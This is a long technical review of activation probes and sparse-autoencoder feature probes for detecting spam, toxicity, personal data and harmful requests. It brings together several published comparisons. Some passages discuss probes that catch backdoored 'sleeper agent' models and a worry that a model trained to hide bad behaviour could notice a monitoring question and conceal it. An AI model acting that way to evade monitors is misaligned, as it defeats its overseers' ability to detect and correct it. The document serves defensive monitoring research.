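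Reading the residual stream at 60% depth instead of at the last layer raised accuracy by only about 0.5 percentage points on average, with changes ranging from −1.1 to +1.3 points. The average gain was 2.4 points when the researchers read a rescaled copy of the stream, which each layer computes before the second of its two operations. Rescaling may help partly because the effect of the probe's penalty on large weights depends on the scale of the inputs. The researchers chose 60% depth and the rescaled copy after seeing results on these same tasks, so the gain is probably a little smaller on new ones.

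Cross-validation can also select a poor layer if the labelled data is too easy or too narrow. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), the standard procedure selected layers 4 and 5 of Llama 3.3 70B for two probes meant to detect lying. Both probes performed poorly or close to chance on most of the other tests. Perhaps the validation examples differed in their wording, which a model's early layers already represent. Later layers gave much better results on some tests but worse results on others, so changing the layer did not fully solve the problem.

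### Detecting spam from a handful of examples

An operator may have thousands of ordinary messages but only a few examples of a new kind of spam. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) studied this situation in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, which they first presented at a 2025 workshop as *Training Reliable Activation Probes With a Handful of Positive Examples*. They mainly wanted to catch rare misbehaviour by AI systems and used spam as a convenient substitute.

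One study trained 13 types of probe on activations from layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, using emails from the Enron collection. The types included linear probes with four pooling rules, an attention probe, and probes on sparse autoencoder features. Each training set contained between 1 and 150 spam emails, plus either 1,750 ordinary emails or as many ordinary emails as spam emails. The study repeated the training ten times with different random splits of the data. It tested the probes on other Enron emails and on SMS messages, with equal numbers of spam and ordinary messages in each test.

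A probe trained on 10 spam emails and 1,750 ordinary ones could do well in training by calling every email ordinary. For the linear and feature-based probes, the researchers therefore gave more weight to errors on the rare class. In this case, each spam email counts 175 times as much as each ordinary one.

The table shows the effect of using 1,750 ordinary emails instead of a balanced set, averaged over the five probe types with the highest AUC. Recall is measured at a 1% false positive rate.

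| Test messages | Spam emails in training | Change in AUC | Change in recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enron email | 1–10 | +0.045 | +0.093 |
| Enron email | 50–150 | 0.000 | +0.015 |
| SMS | 1–10 | +0.012 | −0.031 |
| SMS | 50–150 | −0.011 | −0.059 |

With ten or fewer spam examples, the extra ordinary emails helped the probes catch about nine more of every hundred spam emails. The advantage nearly disappeared once there were 50 or more spam examples. The extra emails probably help because a larger sample covers more of the ways ordinary emails differ from one another, so the probe is less likely to treat one of those differences as a sign of spam. Ordinary mail is plentiful, so adding more takes little effort.

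The extra emails did not clearly help on SMS, and recall fell. The probes had probably learned more about what ordinary email looks like, which is of limited use for judging texts. An operator should collect ordinary examples from the channel the filter will screen.

Selecting the five best types of probe also makes the results look better than they would in practice, because someone with three spam emails can't reliably tell which types are best. The choice of type matters. Attention probes, for example, had lower AUCs when trained with the many ordinary emails, but often had high recall when trained on balanced data.

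Tyagi and Heimersheim then generated more spam by giving GPT-4o-mini between one and ten real spam emails and asking for new ones with different structures. They rejected exact duplicates. For the five best types of probe, doubling the number of spam examples this way worked best, raising AUC by 0.026 and recall by 0.104 on average, about as much as doubling the number of real examples. Across all 13 types, tripling worked best.

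Average performance fell when synthetic emails brought the total to 10 or 20 times the original number, especially when there were very few real emails. The researchers suspect that the probes began to learn the language model's writing style. They also read the synthetic emails and found that some were very similar to each other. Performance fell most for probes that compare a message with the average of each class, perhaps because many similar emails shift the spam average, but feature-based probes kept improving even at 20 times the original number. On SMS, three to five times the original number tended to help, but larger amounts did not help consistently.

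Among Qwen3 models with between 0.6 billion and 14 billion weights, probes on larger models generally needed fewer spam examples. Size helped most with ten or fewer examples, but the trend was uneven, and on SMS some smaller models beat larger ones.

All of these tests were easier than real spam filtering, because the researchers kept only the emails that the model classified correctly when prompted. This suited their purpose, which was to test whether a probe could detect a distinction that the model could already make. But it removed the emails that were hardest for the model, which are the ones most likely to fool a filter. It also means that the same prompt, without a probe, would have classified every remaining email correctly.

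### How many labels a probe needs

A probe can sometimes be built from as few as two examples. Anthropic's *probes catch sleeper agents* describes a detector built from the difference between a model's activations when it answers "yes" and "no" to a question about whether it is doing something dangerous. The detector performed strongly on models that researchers had trained to misbehave in certain situations. In those models, the difference between misbehaving and behaving normally was unusually prominent in the activations, and Anthropic leaves open whether the same would hold for misbehaviour that arose naturally.

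Most tasks need more training examples, and the number depends largely on how varied the target is. Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, trained probes on between 10 and 590 synthetic conversations to detect high-stakes situations, replies that could harm a person, and replies that follow the user's instructions. The tests covered 14 collections of conversations, each for a different kind of case. For instruction-following, the cases included refusing without good reason and contradicting a document the user had supplied.

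To compare the tasks, Checkervarty fitted a curve to each probe's AUC as the number of training examples, n, increased:

A(n) = L + (U − L) / (1 + (n/m)^−k).

L is the level at which the curve starts, U is the level it approaches, and k sets how steeply it rises. The useful parameter is m, the number of examples at which the probe has made half its total improvement.

| Task | Median m over all curves | Median m, training only on the kind tested | AUC on other kinds, synthetic data | AUC on other kinds, real data |
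|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes situations | 22 | 7 | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| Harmful replies | 22 | 7 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Following instructions | 164 | 11 | 0.80 | 0.59 |

The third column shows that no task was especially difficult when the training and test examples were of the same kind. The last two columns show how well probes performed when Checkervarty trained them on one kind and tested them on the others. A probe trained on one kind of high-stakes situation recognised most of the others. Probes trained on one way of failing to follow instructions were often poor at recognising another, so the instruction-following task needed training examples of every kind.

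On Gemma 3 27B, with synthetic data written to cover all the kinds, probes for high-stakes situations stopped improving much after 110 to 170 examples. Probes for instruction-following needed at least 350, and some were still improving at 590. These totals exclude the separate sets of 290 to 1,908 labelled conversations that Checkervarty used to decide when to stop training each probe. An operator with only 100 labels would have to manage without such sets.

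Spam could resemble either case. An operator can find out which by training a probe on one kind of spam, such as fake invoices, and testing it on others, such as lottery scams and advertisements for pills. If the probe does well, a few more examples of any kind will probably be enough. If it doesn't, the operator should collect some examples of each kind, since more fake invoices would help little.

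A few examples from actual use are particularly valuable. McKenzie and colleagues trained a probe on their synthetic messages, then trained it further on examples from the datasets they were testing it on. As few as 32 such examples, half of them high-stakes, improved it significantly. The synthetic messages remained useful even with 256 real examples, and training on them first worked slightly better than mixing the two sets. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) found that asking the model a question about the text before reading its activations can also help when labels are very scarce.

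## Training a probe on interpretable features

Instead of raw activations, a feature-based probe takes the features of a sparse autoencoder as inputs and learns from labelled examples how to combine them. A spam filter of this kind might add up the evidence from features for payment requests, urgent deadlines and lottery prizes.

### Why features might make better inputs

A probe trained on raw activations with few labelled messages can easily separate the classes using patterns that occur in the sample by chance. Features tend to correspond to things that recur in ordinary language, so a probe limited to a short list of them has fewer chance patterns to fit. It should therefore overfit less, especially when labels are scarce or some are wrong.

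Supporters also hope that features work across languages. If the same feature fires on payment requests in English, Korean and Hebrew, a probe can learn that feature's weight from English messages alone. The raw activations may also contain a direction that works in all three languages, but training on English data doesn't favor that direction over one that works only in English.

An operator can see what a feature-based probe relies on by reading the texts that activate its most heavily weighted features. This doesn't work for a probe trained on raw activations, because the individual entries of an activation vector have no interpretable meaning.

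The encoder computes the features from the raw activations, so the features can't contain any information that the activations lack, and some information is lost. Any advantage has to come from making the information easier to find with few labels. But there are many times more features than the activation vector has dimensions, and narrowing them down to a short list also takes labels. With ten spam messages and 100,000 features, some features will differ between the classes by chance.

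### From a list of features to a classifier

The usual method has four steps:

1. Compute every token's features, as for a cutoff on a single feature.
2. Pool the tokens, usually by taking each feature's highest value anywhere in the message.
3. Keep the k features whose averages differ most between spam and ordinary mail.
4. Fit a logistic regression on those k features, with a penalty that sets many of the weights to zero.

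For the third step, if z_i is the pooled value of feature i, the operator ranks the features by

d_i = |average of z_i over spam − average of z_i over ordinary mail|.

Tyagi and Heimersheim, who used this method for some of their spam probes, point out that features differ in scale, so a feature with large values can rank highly even if it barely separates the classes. The invented figures below show this problem for equal numbers of spam and ordinary messages.

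| Feature | Average in spam | Average in ordinary mail | Difference | Difference ÷ overall average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a message | 31.0 | 28.5 | 2.5 | 0.08 |
| Payment requests | 2.4 | 0.6 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Urgent deadlines | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Lottery prizes | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 2.0 |

If k is 2, the plain difference selects the features for the start of a message and for payment requests. Dividing by the overall average replaces the first with a feature for lottery prizes, which is clearly better. This correction matters less when k is larger, because a longer list includes the useful features anyway. Tyagi and Heimersheim kept 1,024 features and left out the correction, citing earlier evidence that it helps only when k is below 32.

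The last step minimises the same average error as logistic regression on raw activations, but with a different penalty:

α × (|w_1| + |w_2| + … + |w_k|).

An L1 penalty adds α times the sum of the weights' absolute values to the average error. It pushes equally hard on small and large weights. An L2 penalty, which uses squared weights, weakens as a weight shrinks, so it makes weights small but rarely zero. With an L1 penalty and an α of 0.1, a feature gets a nonzero weight only if that would reduce the average error by more than 0.1 per unit of weight.

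Suppose the fitted rule is 0.9 × payment requests + 1.4 × lottery prizes − 1.2. A message with values of 2 and 1 on these features scores 1.8 + 1.4 − 1.2 = 2, which means an 88% probability of spam. The operator can see that payment requests contributed 1.8 to the score and lottery prizes 1.4.

Taking the maximum in the second step makes less sense for raw activations than for features. The highest value of the 212th entry may come from one token and that of the 213th from another, and the resulting vector may not resemble the model's activations on any token. (This differs from taking the maximum of a raw probe's scores, which first reduces each token to a single meaningful number.)

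A probe on pooled features is linear in the features but not in the raw activations, because the encoder's thresholds and the max-pooling are both non-linear. It can therefore express some rules that a linear probe on raw activations can't, such as giving a high score to a text with one strong mention of a concept but a low score to a text with a weak trace of it on every token.

An operator can also use labelled examples to choose a few features and build a classifier from them without fitting any weights. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) describes a toxic-text detector that works this way. The method counts how often each feature fires on toxic and clean examples, selects a small set that fire more often on the toxic ones, and uses them directly as a rule. The paper reports strong results on new examples. This is a natural next step for an operator who finds several decent features but no single good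 one.

A larger autoencoder is not necessarily better. Tyagi and Heimersheim got worse results with about 262,000 features than with about 16,000, though the larger autoencoder also had fewer features active per token (259 compared with 408). One possible reason is that features in larger autoencoders miss more examples, as Tian and colleagues found.

### Anthropic's test on prompts about biological weapons

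In October 2024, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic used this method to separate harmful from harmless prompts about biological weapons. They presented the work as preliminary. They trained the probes on synthetic prompts, using middle-layer activations from a small 18-layer model and from Claude 3 Sonnet, for which they had an autoencoder with a million features. They used an L1 penalty for the feature-based probes and an L2 penalty for the probes on raw activations.

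On other synthetic prompts, features with max pooling did about as well as raw activations, or slightly better. Features had the clearest advantage on prompts that the researchers had translated into languages such as Korean and Hebrew, or encoded in formats such as base64, which rewrites text as letters, digits and a few symbols. On these prompts, the feature-based probe had an AUC of 0.96, compared with 0.90 for the raw-activation probe. The gap was smaller on the original prompts. In one example, the raw-activation probe changed its classification of a harmless question about recovering from pneumonia when the question was in text-message spelling, while the feature-based probe classified both versions correctly.

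This is evidence for the claim about languages, but it comes from a favourable setting. 90% of the autoencoder's training text was about biology, so it was not a ready-made autoencoder. The prompts were also translated from synthetic ones, so they kept any patterns that the synthetic data shared with the training set. A feature that responded to one of those patterns in Korean would raise the AUC without detecting anything harmful.

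On a set of human-written prompts, raw activations did slightly better than features for Claude 3 Sonnet. For the smaller model, reading only the last token of these prompts worked better than max pooling, the reverse of the result on synthetic prompts. Bricken and colleagues suspect that max pooling led the probe to overfit the synthetic data, because it gives the probe about a hundred times as many active features per prompt. So a feature-based probe can overfit too, and the pooling rule may affect this as much as the inputs do.

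To recover information the autoencoder loses, the researchers also subtracted its reconstruction from the raw activations, trained a separate probe on the remainder, and gave that probe's output to the feature-based probe as an extra input. Where the feature-based probe had done worse than a probe on raw activations, this closed the gap. Surprisingly, the remainder by itself did about as well on this task as the features or the raw activations. One possible reason is that the autoencoder's training shrinks its feature values, which leaves a little of every feature in the remainder. The researchers did not investigate this further.

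Two choices of training text made a large difference. If the language model learned from conversations with markers for the human's and the assistant's turns, the texts used to train the autoencoder and the probe needed those markers too. Adding biology text to the autoencoder's training data improved results on every set except the human-written one. An operator using a free, general-purpose autoencoder is therefore unlikely to match Anthropic's best figures.

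Bricken and colleagues also fitted decision trees, which classify a prompt through a short series of yes-or-no questions, for cases where a readable rule matters more than accuracy. The trees were less accurate than logistic regression, but trees trained on features beat trees trained on raw activations. A simplified tree used three features, one of which fired on mentions of dangerous pathogens. Its cutoffs were so close to zero that each question was effectively whether a feature had fired, so a safety reviewer could check the rule in a few minutes.

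### Finding a spurious cue

Inspecting the most heavily weighted features revealed a problem in Anthropic's data. One feature counted strongly towards "harmless", but it fired on instructions about academic formatting, which have no bearing on whether a request is dangerous. In three of the synthetic sets, it was active on 10–15% of prompts, most of them harmless. The probe had therefore learned a pattern that held in its training data but would be useless or harmful in practice. Bricken and colleagues confirmed that these formatting instructions could mislead the probe trained on raw activations as well as the feature-based one.

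The researchers had therefore used the features to find a flaw in the raw probe, which did not use them. When they instead looked for weaknesses by examining the raw probe's largest weights, the cues they found had much less effect on either probe. An operator who prefers a raw probe for its accuracy could still train a feature-based probe on the same data, just to see which cues a probe might learn from it.

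Correcting the problem is harder than finding it. When Bricken and colleagues removed the formatting feature and retrained the probe, its performance fell on most of the synthetic sets and did not change on the human-written prompts. This is the expected result if most of the synthetic sets shared the flaw, because a probe that ignores the cue scores lower wherever the cue predicts the label. On the synthetic scores alone, removing the feature would have looked like a mistake.

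*Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) describes a more extensive attempt to remove a spurious cue. The researchers trained a classifier to identify people's professions from their biographies, using data in which gender predicted profession perfectly. No test on that data could reveal whether the classifier had learned to identify profession or gender. They then inspected the features that influenced its decisions and removed the effects of 55 that they judged irrelevant to the task, such as features that promote female-associated language. The method needs no new labels, but it needs a person who can recognise irrelevant features, and removing them may also make the classifier worse at its intended task.

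A probe trained on interpretable features can still learn shortcuts in its dataset. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), which examines detectors of malicious prompts, found that feature-based classifiers relied on such shortcuts too.

### Toxic text in several languages

Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, tested ready-made autoencoders from Gemma Scope on a wider range of tasks, using three Gemma 2 models. The tasks included detecting toxic text, harmful prompts and attempts to bypass a model's restrictions. Some had many classes, such as sorting customers' questions to a bank into 77 types.

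Their preferred method does not select features. It adds up each feature's values over all n tokens,

F = f_1 + f_2 + … + f_n,

and then replaces each total with 1 if it is above 1 and with 0 otherwise. A feature with values of 0.4, 0 and 0.8 on three tokens has a total of 1.2 and becomes a 1. A logistic regression then learns one weight for each feature in the autoencoder. This *binarising* did about as well as the best alternative, which kept only the 20 or 50 strongest features at each token, and took less computation.

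Binarising makes each input easy to read because each feature is either on or off. However, feature values are never negative, so their totals over a text can only grow as the text gets longer. More features will therefore pass the threshold in a long text, even if each is only faintly active, and a probe could use length as a cue.

The feature-based classifiers reached a macro F1 above 0.8. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each class, with rare and common classes weighted equally. The feature-based classifiers often beat a word-based classifier and a probe on the raw activations of the last token. Features from the middle layers usually did best, and wider autoencoders did worse on average.

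The advantage over raw activations is less clear in the detailed toxicity results. The table shows macro F1 for the two 9-billion-parameter models on texts in their original languages.

| Model | Inputs | Layer 9 | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | Features | 0.759 | 0.794 | 0.766 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Raw activations | 0.772 | 0.792 | 0.765 |
| Gemma 2 9B, tuned to follow instructions | Features | 0.754 | 0.784 | 0.751 |
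| Gemma 2 9B, tuned to follow instructions | Raw activations | 0.755 | 0.770 | 0.755 |

The feature-based probe did better than the raw probe in three of the six comparisons and worse in the other three, and no difference was larger than 0.014. The raw probe was also at a disadvantage because it used only the last token, while the feature-based probe used every token. Lamsiyah and colleagues note that in another study, giving raw probes a learned way of pooling the tokens reduced the apparent advantage of pooled features.

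Gallifant and colleagues also used the toxicity data to test whether feature-based probes work across languages. Probes trained on English text worked reasonably well on other languages, but their F1 scores were 15–20% lower than those of probes trained on the language itself. Translating the texts into English first worked no better than training on the original language. An operator with a few hundred labelled Spanish messages should train on those rather than on English ones.

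This partial success may not come from the same features firing on toxic text in every language. Gallifant and colleagues listed the 20 most useful features for each language, and the overlap between English and the other languages was often low, equivalent to about two to eight shared features out of 20. Yet a probe trained on English scored 0.888 on Russian. Presumably much of the transfer comes from lower-ranked features.

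Another experiment used features from smaller models to predict whether the instruction-tuned 9B model would answer a question correctly. Features from the 2B model did nearly as well as the 9B model's own, and sometimes better. A probe can therefore use activations from a different model than the one whose answers it predicts, although these models belong to the same family and the result may not hold for unrelated ones.

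Gallifant and colleagues left out fine-tuned classifiers because they considered fine-tuning less interpretable and outside the scope of their evaluation. That is reasonable in a comparison of interpretable methods, but the baselines in "outperforming baselines" are therefore word counts and last-token probes. The study doesn't test against a fine-tuned classifier, which many companies would otherwise build.

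### Asking the model a question first

*Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, by Tillman and Mossing of OpenAI, compares features with *prompted probing*, another way of improving a probe. The operator adds a question after the text, such as whether the passage contains harassment, and trains a probe on the model's activations at the final token, just before it would answer. The question is meant to make the model gather the relevant evidence from the whole passage into that token's activations. A probe can then use this evidence even if the model's own answer would be wrong.

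They tested both methods on a version of GPT-4o with four tasks: detecting harassment, detecting violence, detecting false answers to factual questions, and classifying film reviews as positive or negative. Their autoencoder had about 512,000 features, with 64 active per token in training. The feature-based probe took each feature's maximum over the text and kept the 1,000 features that differed most between the classes. They compared both methods with an ordinary raw probe on the last token and with asking the model directly.

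Prompted probing made the best use of small training sets. With plenty of labels, feature-based probes did about as well as prompted probing on most tasks. Given enough training data, all the probes could beat the model's own answers, by an especially large margin in spotting false answers.

Prompted probing requires extra computation at the time of use, because the model has to process the question and often the passage again. Tillman and Mossing found that features did better than raw activations when this extra computation wasn't available. They recommend prompted probing if the operator has enough compute for it, feature-based probes if someone has the resources to train an autoencoder beforehand, and probes on raw activations otherwise. Combining prompted probing with features gave little further benefit.

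If the question comes after the passage, the model can process the passage once and then process a separate question for each category, such as harassment or violence, with each question adding only a few tokens. Putting the question both before and after the passage worked slightly better, but the model then had to process the whole passage again for every category.

The film reviews were an exception. With few labels, max-pooled features did worse on them than methods that read only the last token. Tillman and Mossing think the model's activations at the end of the review already held most of the information about sentiment, so the other tokens mainly added noise. Features read at the last token did better, and they matched raw activations when read before the encoder set low values to zero.

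Further tests suggest that the benefit of features came from the autoencoder's set of directions, together with pooling over the whole text, and not from sparsity as such. Max pooling substantially improved feature-based probes but made probes on raw activations worse. Skipping the step that sets low values to zero made no substantial difference to the max-pooled probes, and neither did the choice between L1 and L2 penalties. The number of features also mattered little. With the most training data, ten features gave competitive results on harassment.

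Feature-based probes trained on English passages carried over worse to passages in other languages than raw probes with similar accuracy on English. Prompted probes carried over well. Anthropic's seemingly contradictory result came from test prompts that were translations of English ones, so only the language or format changed. People writing in another language may also write about different things and insult each other in different ways, so Tillman and Mossing's test is closer to what a company would face when it launches in a new country. However, their test set for harassment had only 149 positive examples across all languages, so small differences in the harassment results mean little.

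They also raise a worry about prompted probing that doesn't apply to the other methods. The added question signals to the model that somebody is checking a text, which an ordinary probe doesn't do. If the model is checking its own output, and training has given it a reason to hide bad behaviour, the question could trigger the hiding. They saw no sign of this in their results on false answers, but that experiment gave the model no strong incentive to deceive.

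Tillman and Mossing did not run a comparison with fine-tuning, but they mention anecdotally that a much smaller fine-tuned moderation model matched or slightly beat their best methods on harassment and violence. That model was trained on a different, larger set of examples, so the result doesn't show which method is better with the same labels. It does suggest that a company with many labelled examples should at least try fine-tuning.

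### Finding personal data at Rakuten

The best-known commercial use of feature-based probes is at Rakuten, a Japanese internet company that wanted to remove personal data from messages to its AI agents before passing them to outside model providers. Staff from Rakuten and Goodfire, a company that specialises in examining the internals of AI models, describe the project in Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (October 2025). Goodfire sells the tools used in the project and advertises them in *How Rakuten secures reliable AI experiences for 44M+ monthly users*.

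This task was harder than classifying whole messages. The system had to label each token as part of a name, an address, a phone number, an email address or none of these, so that it could remove exactly the right words. It also had to work in both English and Japanese. The developers could not train it on customers' personal data, so they trained it on synthetic messages, but they could test it on real ones.

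The probes used activations from a *sidecar model*, a smaller language model that runs beside the main one. Running the sidecar, Llama 3.1 8B, takes extra computation that probing the main model would avoid. Goodfire trained an autoencoder with 32,768 features on layer 12, using English and Japanese text. It used tree-based classifiers rather than the linear probes of the earlier studies. The final classifier was a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees. The raw probe used XGBoost, another method that combines many trees, because it gave the best results for raw activations.

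On the real messages, the feature-based probe had higher recall than the raw probes, including those with learned attention. The raw probe with XGBoost lost much more performance between synthetic and real data than the feature-based probe did. This is the strongest published case for using features in practice, because the real messages differed from the training data in format, length and mix of personal data, and nobody had designed those differences to suit the method.

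Goodfire also asked Llama 3.1 8B to find the personal data. Its answers had an F1 of 51%, compared with 96% for the feature-based probe on the same model. The activations held much that the model's answers did not express. But the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of reading activations from the benefit of training, because the probe was trained on labelled examples. It also gives no reason to prefer features to raw activations, since both come from the same model.

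The more important comparison was with DeBERTa, a considerably smaller language model that Goodfire fine-tuned for the task on synthetic data. Goodfire counted an exact match when a classifier marked precisely the right tokens, and a partial match when it flagged at least half of an item's tokens as personal data of any kind. DeBERTa equalled the feature-based probe on exact matches and beat it on partial ones. The probe therefore missed most or all of an item more often, which is a worse mistake than marking the item imprecisely when the aim is to stop personal data from leaking.

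Goodfire acknowledges that fine-tuning is the better choice for some uses, but argues that probes are easier to extend. Once the sidecar is running, adding a detector for another kind of content means training another small probe, which doesn't change the existing detectors. Extending a fine-tuned model means either training it further, which can make it worse at what it already does, or running a second model. This is a good argument for a company that expects to need many detectors, but one that only wanted to find these four kinds of personal data would have had good reason to choose DeBERTa.

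The developers were surprised that features beat raw activations, since most earlier research had found otherwise. They suggest possible reasons. The difference between synthetic and real messages may have been larger than in earlier tests. Their autoencoder was relatively small, with eight features for each entry of the activation vector instead of the 32 in most earlier work. The smaller size may have kept it from splitting concepts too finely. They also classified single tokens instead of whole texts, and much of their data was in Japanese, which Llama 3.1 8B does not officially support.

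Their additional experiments give some support to the last of these. On data like the training set, probes trained on features did better than probes trained on raw activations for Japanese and for mixed Japanese and English, but not for English alone. But the Japanese test used a different version of Llama and a larger autoencoder, so its results aren't directly comparable with the others. Goodfire also deliberately mislabelled between 1% and 50% of the training data by marking some personal data as the wrong type. Feature-based probes generally handled these errors better, even on English. This fits the argument that a probe trained on features has fewer accidental patterns to learn.

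Rakuten's system also offers limited evidence on interpretability. Goodfire reports that the features its probe relied on are very interpretable, but it did not publish the findings. A random forest is harder to interpret than a short weighted sum, because a feature's effect on the result can depend on many other features. The operator can still check which features matter most, but can't add up their contributions as in the spam example.

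Goodfire's later experience suggests that the Rakuten result was an exception. Myra Deng, Goodfire's head of product, said in a February 2026 interview on the Latent Space podcast, *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*, that the company had first tried feature-based probes for detecting false answers, harmful intent and personal data, but that probes on raw activations seemed to do better in many cases. She attributed the Rakuten result largely to noisy data and said that features had not had the same advantage when the data was good. Larger comparisons by other researchers had also mostly favoured raw activations.

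## Whether features work better than raw activations

Features do not work better than raw activations on most tasks. The broadest evidence comes from Kantamneni and colleagues, who compared the two on 113 classification tasks. They had expected features to help in difficult conditions, such as when examples were scarce, labels were wrong or the text was unfamiliar.

### The 113-task comparison

The tasks ranged from recognising front-page headlines and Manhattan addresses to judging whether one sentence follows from another. Each had two classes, and the texts were between 5 and 1,024 tokens long. The researchers used Gemma 2 9B and read the last token at layer 20, where probes on raw activations did best. They trained five kinds of classifier on the raw activations:

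- logistic regression;
- logistic regression on only the directions along which the activations vary most;
- nearest neighbours, which labels a text according to the most similar training texts;
- XGBoost, which Goodfire also used for its raw probe;
- a small neural network.

The feature-based probes were logistic regressions on 16 or 128 features, chosen by how much each feature's average activation differed between the classes. The features came from Gemma Scope autoencoders with about 16,000, 131,000 and a million features.

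With so many classifiers, some feature-based probe will beat the raw-activation probes on some test data by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore tested whether an operator who could use features would get a better classifier than one who couldn't. Each operator chooses the classifier with the highest AUC on validation data (labelled examples kept out of training), and the researchers then measure how well it does on separate test data. They call this the "quiver of arrows" test, because it measures whether adding an arrow improves the quiver. These invented figures show how it works.

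| Classifier | AUC on validation data | AUC on test data |
|---|---|---|
| Raw activations, logistic regression | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Raw activations, nearest neighbours | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| 16 features | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| 128 features | 0.94 | 0.91 |

Without feature probes, the operator chooses logistic regression and gets a test AUC of 0.92. When the operator also has feature probes to choose from, they pick the one on 128 features and get 0.91, which is 0.01 worse. A researcher who looked at the test scores first could report that a feature probe did best, with 0.93, but an operator would have had no reason to pick that probe.

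In standard conditions, with balanced classes and up to 1,024 training examples, the procedure picked a feature-based probe on 14 of the 113 tasks. Average test AUC was slightly lower than with raw activations alone. In a repeat of the test on Llama 3.1 8B with a different set of autoencoders, features did clearly better on a few tasks but gave no significant improvement overall.

Raw activations still did better when the researchers compared the best feature-based probe directly with the best raw one, without the selection step. The test with selection may put features at a disadvantage, as the researchers acknowledge, because adding several feature-based probes at once creates more chances for one of them to do well on the validation data by luck.

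The results also count against the main argument for features, which is that a probe using only a few of them is less likely to overfit. On almost every task, AUC kept rising as the probe used more features, up to 512. The gains began to level off only near the end of that range, which is why Tyagi and Heimersheim gave their spam probes 1,024 features. Probes also worked better with autoencoders that had more features active per token. With plenty of labels, a probe using 16 features was a worse classifier than one using 512, though a list of 16 is easier to read.

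### Scarce, unbalanced, mislabelled and shifted data

Features might still have helped in the harder conditions for which Kantamneni and colleagues had expected an advantage, so they tested four of them.

| Condition | What they varied | What they compared |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | From 2 to 1,024 training examples | The best choice with and without features |
| Unbalanced classes | From 5% to 95% positive examples | The best choice with and without features |
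| Wrong labels | From 0% to 50% of training labels reversed at random | One feature-based probe and logistic regression |
| Shifted data | Eight tasks with altered test texts | One feature-based probe and logistic regression |

The selection procedure depends on reliable validation data, so it was dropped for the last two conditions. If a third of the validation labels are wrong, the classifier with the highest validation AUC may not be the best one.

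Features gave no meaningful average improvement at any amount of data, class balance or rate of wrong labels. The procedure still chose them often, on up to 40 tasks in a single setting. With very few examples, however, many of these choices came from ties, because several classifiers scored perfectly on a handful of validation texts and the researchers broke ties in favour of features.

The test data was less unbalanced than what most real filters handle. The rarest class made up 5% of the examples, whereas harmful requests may be one message in thousands. The tests also used AUC, which is a poor measure of performance at very low false positive rates.

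The shifted data consisted of harder versions of a grammar task and a sentence-pair task, three phrase-detection tasks in another language, and three tasks about historical figures with altered names or cartoon characters. Each test had 300 examples. The feature-based probe often did worse than logistic regression on raw activations.

The probe may have done worse on the shifted data because it had picked up features unrelated to the task. To test this, the researchers took the eight strongest features for each of three tasks, had a language model rank them by relevance, and removed the least relevant. This raised AUC on the shifted data by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on another, and did not help on the third. The shift had lowered AUC by far more than that. So the main problem was that even relevant features failed on the new texts, like the "living room" feature that did not activate in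 French. The ranking was also unreliable. On the French texts, the feature the model ranked last, supposedly about laboratory equipment, had the highest AUC of the eight.

### How stronger baselines reduced the advantage

These tests used only the last token, while Anthropic's experiment, whose results were more favourable to features, had pooled features over the whole prompt. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore ran another comparison on a random sample of their tasks.

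| Feature-based probe | Raw-activation probe | Tasks on which features won |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | Last token | 2.2% |
| Maximum over all tokens | Last token | 19.6% |
| Last token or maximum, whichever validates better | Last token or learned attention, whichever validates better | 8.7% |

Pooling made features look much more useful, but over half of that advantage disappeared once the raw probe could also use the whole text. The paper mentions 60 tasks, but its full results list 46, and the percentages match one, nine and four wins out of 46. These counts are small, and several tasks were so easy that nearly every classifier had an AUC of 1.000, so a win can mean very little. The direction of the change is still informative, because the tasks and the model stayed the same and the feature-based probes also gained a choice of pooling rule.

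Learned attention helped most on some of the difficult tasks. For hate speech, it raised the raw probe's AUC from 0.722 to 0.812, while no feature-based probe got above 0.788. For addresses in Manhattan, it raised AUC from 0.780 to 0.872, and the best feature-based probe reached 0.805. The choice of method hardly mattered for spam text messages, where every method had an AUC of at least 0.995.

Anthropic had also pooled its raw activations, but it took the maximum of each entry separately. Kantamneni and colleagues found that this works poorly, as one would expect when individual entries have no fixed meaning. Using this pooling rule for both kinds of probe is therefore an unfair comparison, because the rule suits features but makes probes on raw activations perform worse.

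Raw probes also matched some of the features' advantages in finding flawed data. The researchers first found the wrong labels in the CoLA grammar dataset by using a feature. They then listed the sentences that CoLA labels grammatical but that a raw probe most confidently classified as ungrammatical. This list also included mislabeled sentences, such as "Susan hopes herself to sleep." The raw probe had learned enough about grammar from the flawed labels to classify some of the mislabeled sentences correctly.

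Neither list consists only of errors. The feature's top five includes "Gilgamesh wanted to seduce Ishtar, and seduce Ishtar he did", which is unusual but grammatical. The 25% error rate from a vote of language models is probably also too high, since native speakers in an earlier check disagreed with only 13% of the labels.

A raw probe's weights can't be read one by one, but its highest-scoring tokens also show what it responds to. The researchers ran one probe over more than 2.5 million tokens of ordinary text, looked at the tokens with the highest scores, and found that their detector of AI-written text had learned to react to punctuation. Feature-based probes still make this easier, because they can separate cues that a raw probe merges into one score, and because websites such as Neuronpedia already describe many features.

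### Google DeepMind's test on harmful requests

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a more detailed study of a single task, detecting harmful user requests. They chose it because they thought features might have an advantage on new kinds of data, and because people would want such a detector even if they didn't care about interpretability.

The training data combined harmful requests from one public collection with ordinary instructions from another. To make the task harder, the researchers added jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to make a chatbot comply with requests it would normally refuse. They also made harmless prompts from harmful text, for example by asking the model only to count the words in a dangerous request. A classifier that reacted to alarming words would wrongly label these prompts harmful.

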